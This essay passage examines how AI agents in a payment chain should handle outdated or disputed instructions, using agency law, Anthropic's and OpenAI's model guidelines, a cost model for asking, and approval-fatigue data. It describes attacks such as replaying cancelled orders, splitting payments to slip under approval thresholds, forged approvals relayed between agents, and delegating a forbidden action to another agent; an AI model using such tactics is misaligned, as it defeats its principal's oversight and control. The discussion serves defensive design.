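Suppose Lena hasn't cancelled. The goods arrive at 09:55, and the warehouse adds to its confirmation that a third of the boxes are crushed. Every formal check still passes, but a human clerk who read the warehouse's note would probably ring Lena before sending €18,000. The payment agent has to decide whether to pay, ask or refuse.

### The test in agency law

Courts have long judged people who act on someone else's old instructions. Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US law, an agent has *actual authority* if, "at the time of taking action", the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the action taken. The test therefore applies when the money moves rather than when Lena writes the order.

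Section 2.02, which Open Casebook quotes, requires agents to interpret their instructions in context, including any circumstances they have notice of. A clerk who knows about the crushed boxes must take them into account when interpreting "once delivery is confirmed".

Under section 3.10, Lena can revoke the agent's authority whenever she likes, but the revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. Under section 3.09, authority also ends when circumstances arise from which the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". Lena doesn't have to send a message for this to happen, but the agent can't draw that conclusion from circumstances it has no way to know about.

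If people had done the agents' jobs in the original story, the planner's authority would have ended at 09:40, when Lena cancelled. The payment clerk hadn't heard about the cancellation and could reasonably believe at 10:00 that she still wanted the payment, so under the wording of section 2.01 the clerk probably had actual authority. Section 3.15 makes an agent who appoints a subagent responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, which puts the blame on the planner. This is fair, but it doesn't recover the money.

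Agency law is only an analogy here. According to Kleinberger's (2011) textbook on the subject, a computer program can't legally be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary.

### Why outsiders may rely on authority that has ended

Suppose the company withdraws a human buyer's authority at 09:40, and at 10:00 the buyer orders more goods from a supplier who doesn't know. The company may still have to pay for them. Under section 2.03, the buyer has *apparent authority* if the supplier reasonably believes the buyer is authorised and that belief is based on something the company communicated. Under section 3.11, apparent authority can outlast actual authority, ending when the supplier can no longer reasonably hold that belief.

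A fixed end date may not end an agent's authority for everyone. Under the Montana Legislature's *Circumstances that terminate agency*, when an agency's term expires, the agency ends only for people who have notice of the termination.

The usual justification is practical. Singapore Law Watch explains that if outsiders could rely only on actual authority, they would have to investigate every agent before doing business, which would make trade slower and more expensive. Another justification is fairness. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that people who choose to act through agents shouldn't escape the consequences of that choice.

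If courts treated signed tokens in the same way, a company that cancelled an agent's authority internally could still owe money to a supplier whose verifier had accepted the agent's token. The company would need to publish the revocation where the supplier's verifier looks. However, the difficulty of checking is a weaker excuse when software can check a token's status in a fraction of a second, so a supplier that skips the check may find it harder to argue that relying on the token was reasonable.

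### What developers tell their models

Suppose Lena's agents all run on Claude, and one tells another, "Lena has approved payment despite the damage." Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), how the recipient should treat this message depends on whether the sender directs it or is its subagent. An agent that directs subagents counts as their operator or user, so they should normally follow its instructions. Anything they send back counts only as information, even if it contains an instruction. So if a subagent reports Lena's approval, the agent directing it can't treat that report alone as authorisation to pay.

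The closest rule for a report passed down the chain is the one on claims of higher authority. If a user's message contains unverified text that supposedly comes from the operator (the company that set Claude up), Claude should be wary of trusting that text more than it trusts the user. By the same reasoning, the purchasing agent's report should carry no more authority than the purchasing agent has. If that agent can't approve payment for damaged goods, it doesn't gain that authority by quoting Lena.

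Claude needs less proof to follow a request for more caution, because it would usually follow such a request even from an ordinary user. For example, it needs less evidence to act on "Lena says to wait" than on "Lena says to go ahead".

*Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better* objects that the constitution hardly covers communication between agents. The constitution's rules on direction partly answer this, and Anthropic expects to provide more detailed guidance for systems with several models.

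OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar hierarchy, in which models follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should now use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also reports a new note in the revised spec that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action. If Lena forbids payment before delivery, the planning agent shouldn't have the payment agent pay early. This rule restrains the agent that delegates, but it doesn't help the payment agent if the restriction was dropped before the task reached it.

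Another change lets users override the rule on controlling side effects. It therefore matters more whether an agent that passes on "Lena doesn't mind the side effects" counts as the user.

The Spec tells a model to check when it expects that a person might not endorse a request on reflection. The model may raise overlooked consequences, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision the person has already made. Under section 3.09, by contrast, an agent's authority can end because of what the principal would probably think. The two are compatible if a prediction can justify stopping but not doing something else. The payment agent may hold the €18,000 because of the crushed boxes, but it shouldn't decide by itself that Lena would want to pay €12,000.

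Both documents describe how Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to behave. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A company using an agent therefore can't assume that it will ask just because its developer wants it to.

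### A simple model of when to ask

A simple calculation can help to decide when a question is worth the interruption. It is only an illustration, and all the figures are invented. Suppose wishes change at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. An instruction that is t hours old is then outdated with probability

p = 1 − exp(−rt).

Let L be the loss from carrying out an outdated instruction and c the cost of asking. Asking pays when pL > c, or equivalently when

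t > −ln(1 − c/L) / r.

The table shows how old an instruction must be before a €20 question is worthwhile:

| Loss if outdated | One change every 50 hours (r = 0.02) | One change every 500 hours (r = 0.002) |
|---|---|---|
| €18,000 | 3.3 minutes | 33 minutes |
| €2,000 | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| €200 | 5.3 hours | 53 hours |
| €20 or less | Never | Never |

At 10:00 Lena's order is an hour old. With r = 0.02, there is a 2% chance that it is outdated, so the expected loss is €356. Asking costs €20, so it would stop being worthwhile only if she changed her mind about 18 times less often.

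The order's age must be measured from the last time Lena confirmed it, not from the latest handoff, because the purchasing agent can sign a handoff at any time.

The €20 is the cost of interrupting a person, whereas querying the order system costs almost nothing. The verifier should therefore query it before every payment and ask Lena only if doubts remain after checking the record. Ordinary code, rather than a model, should make the query, because most of the models in Santos-Grueiro's tests seldom used a status tool.

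The model treats every hour alike and leaves out known events, but news can make even a one-minute-old instruction doubtful. If the crushed boxes mean there is a 40% chance that Lena no longer wants to pay in full, the expected loss is as much as €7,200, however old her order is. A useful rule for agents therefore needs a list of events after which the agent must always ask again, such as damaged goods or a change in the supplier's bank details.

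It is also a poor guide to attacks, because attackers don't act at random. Someone who holds a copy of a valid order can wait until Lena cancels it and then use it, so p is close to 1 however recent the order is. An attacker can also exploit the threshold by splitting €18,000 into 90 payments of €200, each of which could go through without a question for more than five hours. So the verifier should calculate L from the total the payments could reach.

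Finally, the model assumes that waiting is free. Let D be the harm from delaying something Lena still wants. Asking then pays only if

pL > c + (1 − p)D.

Suppose the supplier offers a 2% discount, worth €360, that ends at 10:05, and Lena can't answer before then. Asking at 10:00 would cost an expected €373 (€20 plus €353 in lost discount), slightly more than the €356 it would save. The payment agent should pay, unless it also has information about the crushed boxes.

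### Approval fatigue

The calculation also assumes that Lena reads the question. People who must approve many actions eventually stop checking them closely, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

The best figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code users approved 97% of the coding agent's requests to take individual actions. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor give a coding task to 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

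The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't harm their own projects. People may take more care with their own work. The decline during a session could also partly reflect which testers reached the later requests, since those who approved everything quickly may have seen more requests. Anthropic also used the study to justify a change to its own product.

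That change replaced most approval requests with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier probably wouldn't do as well with Lena's cancellation, because the commands in the study were visibly dangerous, while a payment of €18,000 looks the same whether or not it is wanted.

If a person catches only a fraction q of outdated instructions, asking is worthwhile when pqL > c. With q = 0.136, the threshold for an €18,000 loss rises from 3.3 minutes to 25 minutes, and for a €200 loss from 5.3 hours to 66 hours. Lena would probably do better than the testers, because she only has to remember whether she has cancelled. But each unnecessary question makes her less likely to read the next one, and the €20 cost of asking doesn't include this effect.

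Too many questions can also lead people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had bypassed Claude Code's approval requests or told it not to ask again about shell commands.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of the plan rejections were probably just requests for a better plan, but the difference is still a reason to ask Lena one question about the afternoon's payments, with the damaged delivery listed first, instead of ten separate questions.

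Software can also answer routine questions. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Janus that first applies the user's standing rules and sends only the remaining cases to an assistant, which can consult the user. Lena could set a rule that approves undamaged deliveries from regular suppliers, so she hears only about exceptions.

### Whom to ask

The payment agent could most easily ask the purchasing agent, which gave it the job. The purchasing agent can explain what its message meant within seconds, without interrupting anyone. It is the right agent to ask if, for example, it wrote "pay the usual account" in the handoff and the supplier has two accounts.

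It can't confirm whether Lena still wants to pay. In the original story, it would have answered "yes" without knowing that she had cancelled. A question sent up the chain would have had to pass through the planning agent, which never forwarded her cancellation.

Surapani and colleagues likewise treat the human user as the source of legitimate authority. They don't inherently trust an orchestrating agent, such as Lena's planner, to make decisions. The payment agent should therefore ask the agent that wrote a handoff to clarify its meaning, but ask Lena whether to go ahead, through a channel that the other agents don't control.

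Some questions may need to go to someone other than Lena. Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires an agent to follow lawful instructions from the principal and from people the principal has designated. Her company could let the warehouse manager decide whether a delivery is acceptable, but let only Lena or her deputy approve payment for a damaged one. The payment agent needs a list of who can decide what beforehand. Otherwise, any agent in the chain could name a convenient person to ask.

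### Authenticating the answer

Lena's answer is another message that somebody could forge, alter or replay. A note from the purchasing agent that "Lena says yes" isn't enough, and neither is yesterday's "yes" to a similar question. Instead, the order system could show her the question after she logs in and have her device sign the answer. The signed text should contain the question's nonce, the invoice number, the amount, the supplier's account, the version of the order and a short expiry time.

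Zhou and Zhang describe a similar approach, a protocol called SUDP that ties the user's approval to a standard description of one operation. A separate program holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out only the matching operation. An agent therefore can't use Lena's "yes" to pay a different supplier.

A genuine answer is of little use if the question was misleading. "Approve invoice 4471?" doesn't mention the crushed boxes. In agency law, section 8.06 covers when a principal's consent excuses conduct that would otherwise breach an agent's duty of loyalty. The agent must first disclose the material facts, and the consent must concern a specific act or a type of act that the principal could expect. A better question for Lena would be "A third of the boxes arrived crushed. Pay the full €18,000, or hold the payment?" The order system should take the facts from the warehouse's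 record, so an agent in the chain can't leave out the damage.

Her answer begins to age as soon as she gives it, so the verifier still has to check the order just before paying.

### A standing order

In January Lena tells an agent to pay a cleaning firm €50 after each daily visit until further notice. People expect a standing order to last, so the earlier rate of 0.02 changes an hour is too high here. At that rate, the order would almost certainly be outdated by November. Suppose instead that Lena changes such orders once a year on average. If the agent considers each €50 payment separately, asking her becomes worthwhile only when the order is about six months old.

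That interval is much too long, because an outdated standing order loses another €50 every day until somebody notices. Let T be the number of days between questions, m the daily payment and λ the chance per day that Lena's wish changes. On average, a change comes halfway between two questions, so the daily cost is roughly

c/T + λmT/2,

which is lowest when

T = √(2c / λm) = √(2 × 20 × 365 / 50) ≈ 17 days.

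The agent should therefore ask every two or three weeks. It could combine the question with others about standing orders to avoid tiring Lena.

Some events should prompt an agent to ask sooner. If the company closes the office, a reasonable person would conclude that it no longer wants a cleaner, even if nobody cancels the order. If Lena leaves the company, her successor should confirm the order.

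Standing instructions are becoming more common. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "always-on" agents with continuing responsibilities. Users set their goals and define what they may do on their own, and a separate check runs before they act. A €50 daily limit reduces the damage, but it doesn't show whether the company still wants the cleaner. An end date in the token itself would at least be visible to every verifier that reads it, so the order would lapse unless Lena renewed it.

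### An emergency stop

At 09:58 the payment agent receives an unsigned message: "This is Lena. Stop all payments now." The agent can't tell whether Lena sent it. Even if only one such message in 20 is genuine, ignoring it and making an €18,000 payment puts an average of €900 at risk, while a 15-minute pause does almost no harm. The agent should pause payments, then ask Lena through the order system whether she sent the message.

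The developers' rules also favour stopping. Anthropic wants Claude to pause when the request genuinely comes from the company, and to express any disagreement instead of resisting, because doing nothing is rarely harmful. Mowshowitz reports that under OpenAI's Spec, models should likewise support correction and shutdown.

But a pause should end after 15 minutes unless someone with authority confirms the stop, so that it doesn't become a cancellation just because nobody has disproved the message. The agent also shouldn't keep granting new pauses to the same unverified sender, who could otherwise block payments all day. The agent should require a signed instruction to restart payments after a confirmed stop, because a forged restart can do more damage than a forged pause.

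Stopping isn't always safe. If the agent has sold dollars to buy euros and the second half of the exchange hasn't gone through, stopping immediately leaves the company exposed to the exchange rate. For work like this, the company has to decide in advance which steps the agent should finish before it stops.

### An unreachable principal

Suppose the payment agent asks about the crushed boxes at 10:00, but Lena is on a flight until 14:00. The invoice isn't due until Friday, so waiting does no harm. The agent can prepare the payment and hold it, just as a verifier fails closed when a status query gets no answer. For the same reason, it shouldn't follow a rule such as "no reply within ten minutes means yes".

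Waiting is sometimes the more harmful choice. Suppose Lena also told an agent at 09:00 to book a repair costing up to €400 if the company's cold store got too warm. At noon the temperature rises, and €18,000 of food will spoil before she lands. Her instruction has about a 6% chance of being outdated, so the agent risks an average of €23 by booking the repair but could lose almost all the stock by waiting. It should book the repair and message her about it.

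The emergency doesn't increase the agent's authority. If the repair firm quotes €4,000, the agent needs approval from someone authorized to give it, however fast the food is warming. It should also get the temperature from the company's own sensor, because a dishonest repair firm has a reason to claim that there is no time to ask.

Lena can make these choices easier by planning for her absence. Her order could name a deputy for any question she hasn't answered by noon, and state that the payment should wait until she lands if the deputy doesn't answer either. Similarly, section 3.08 of the Restatement allows a written document to keep an agent's authority in force after the principal loses capacity.
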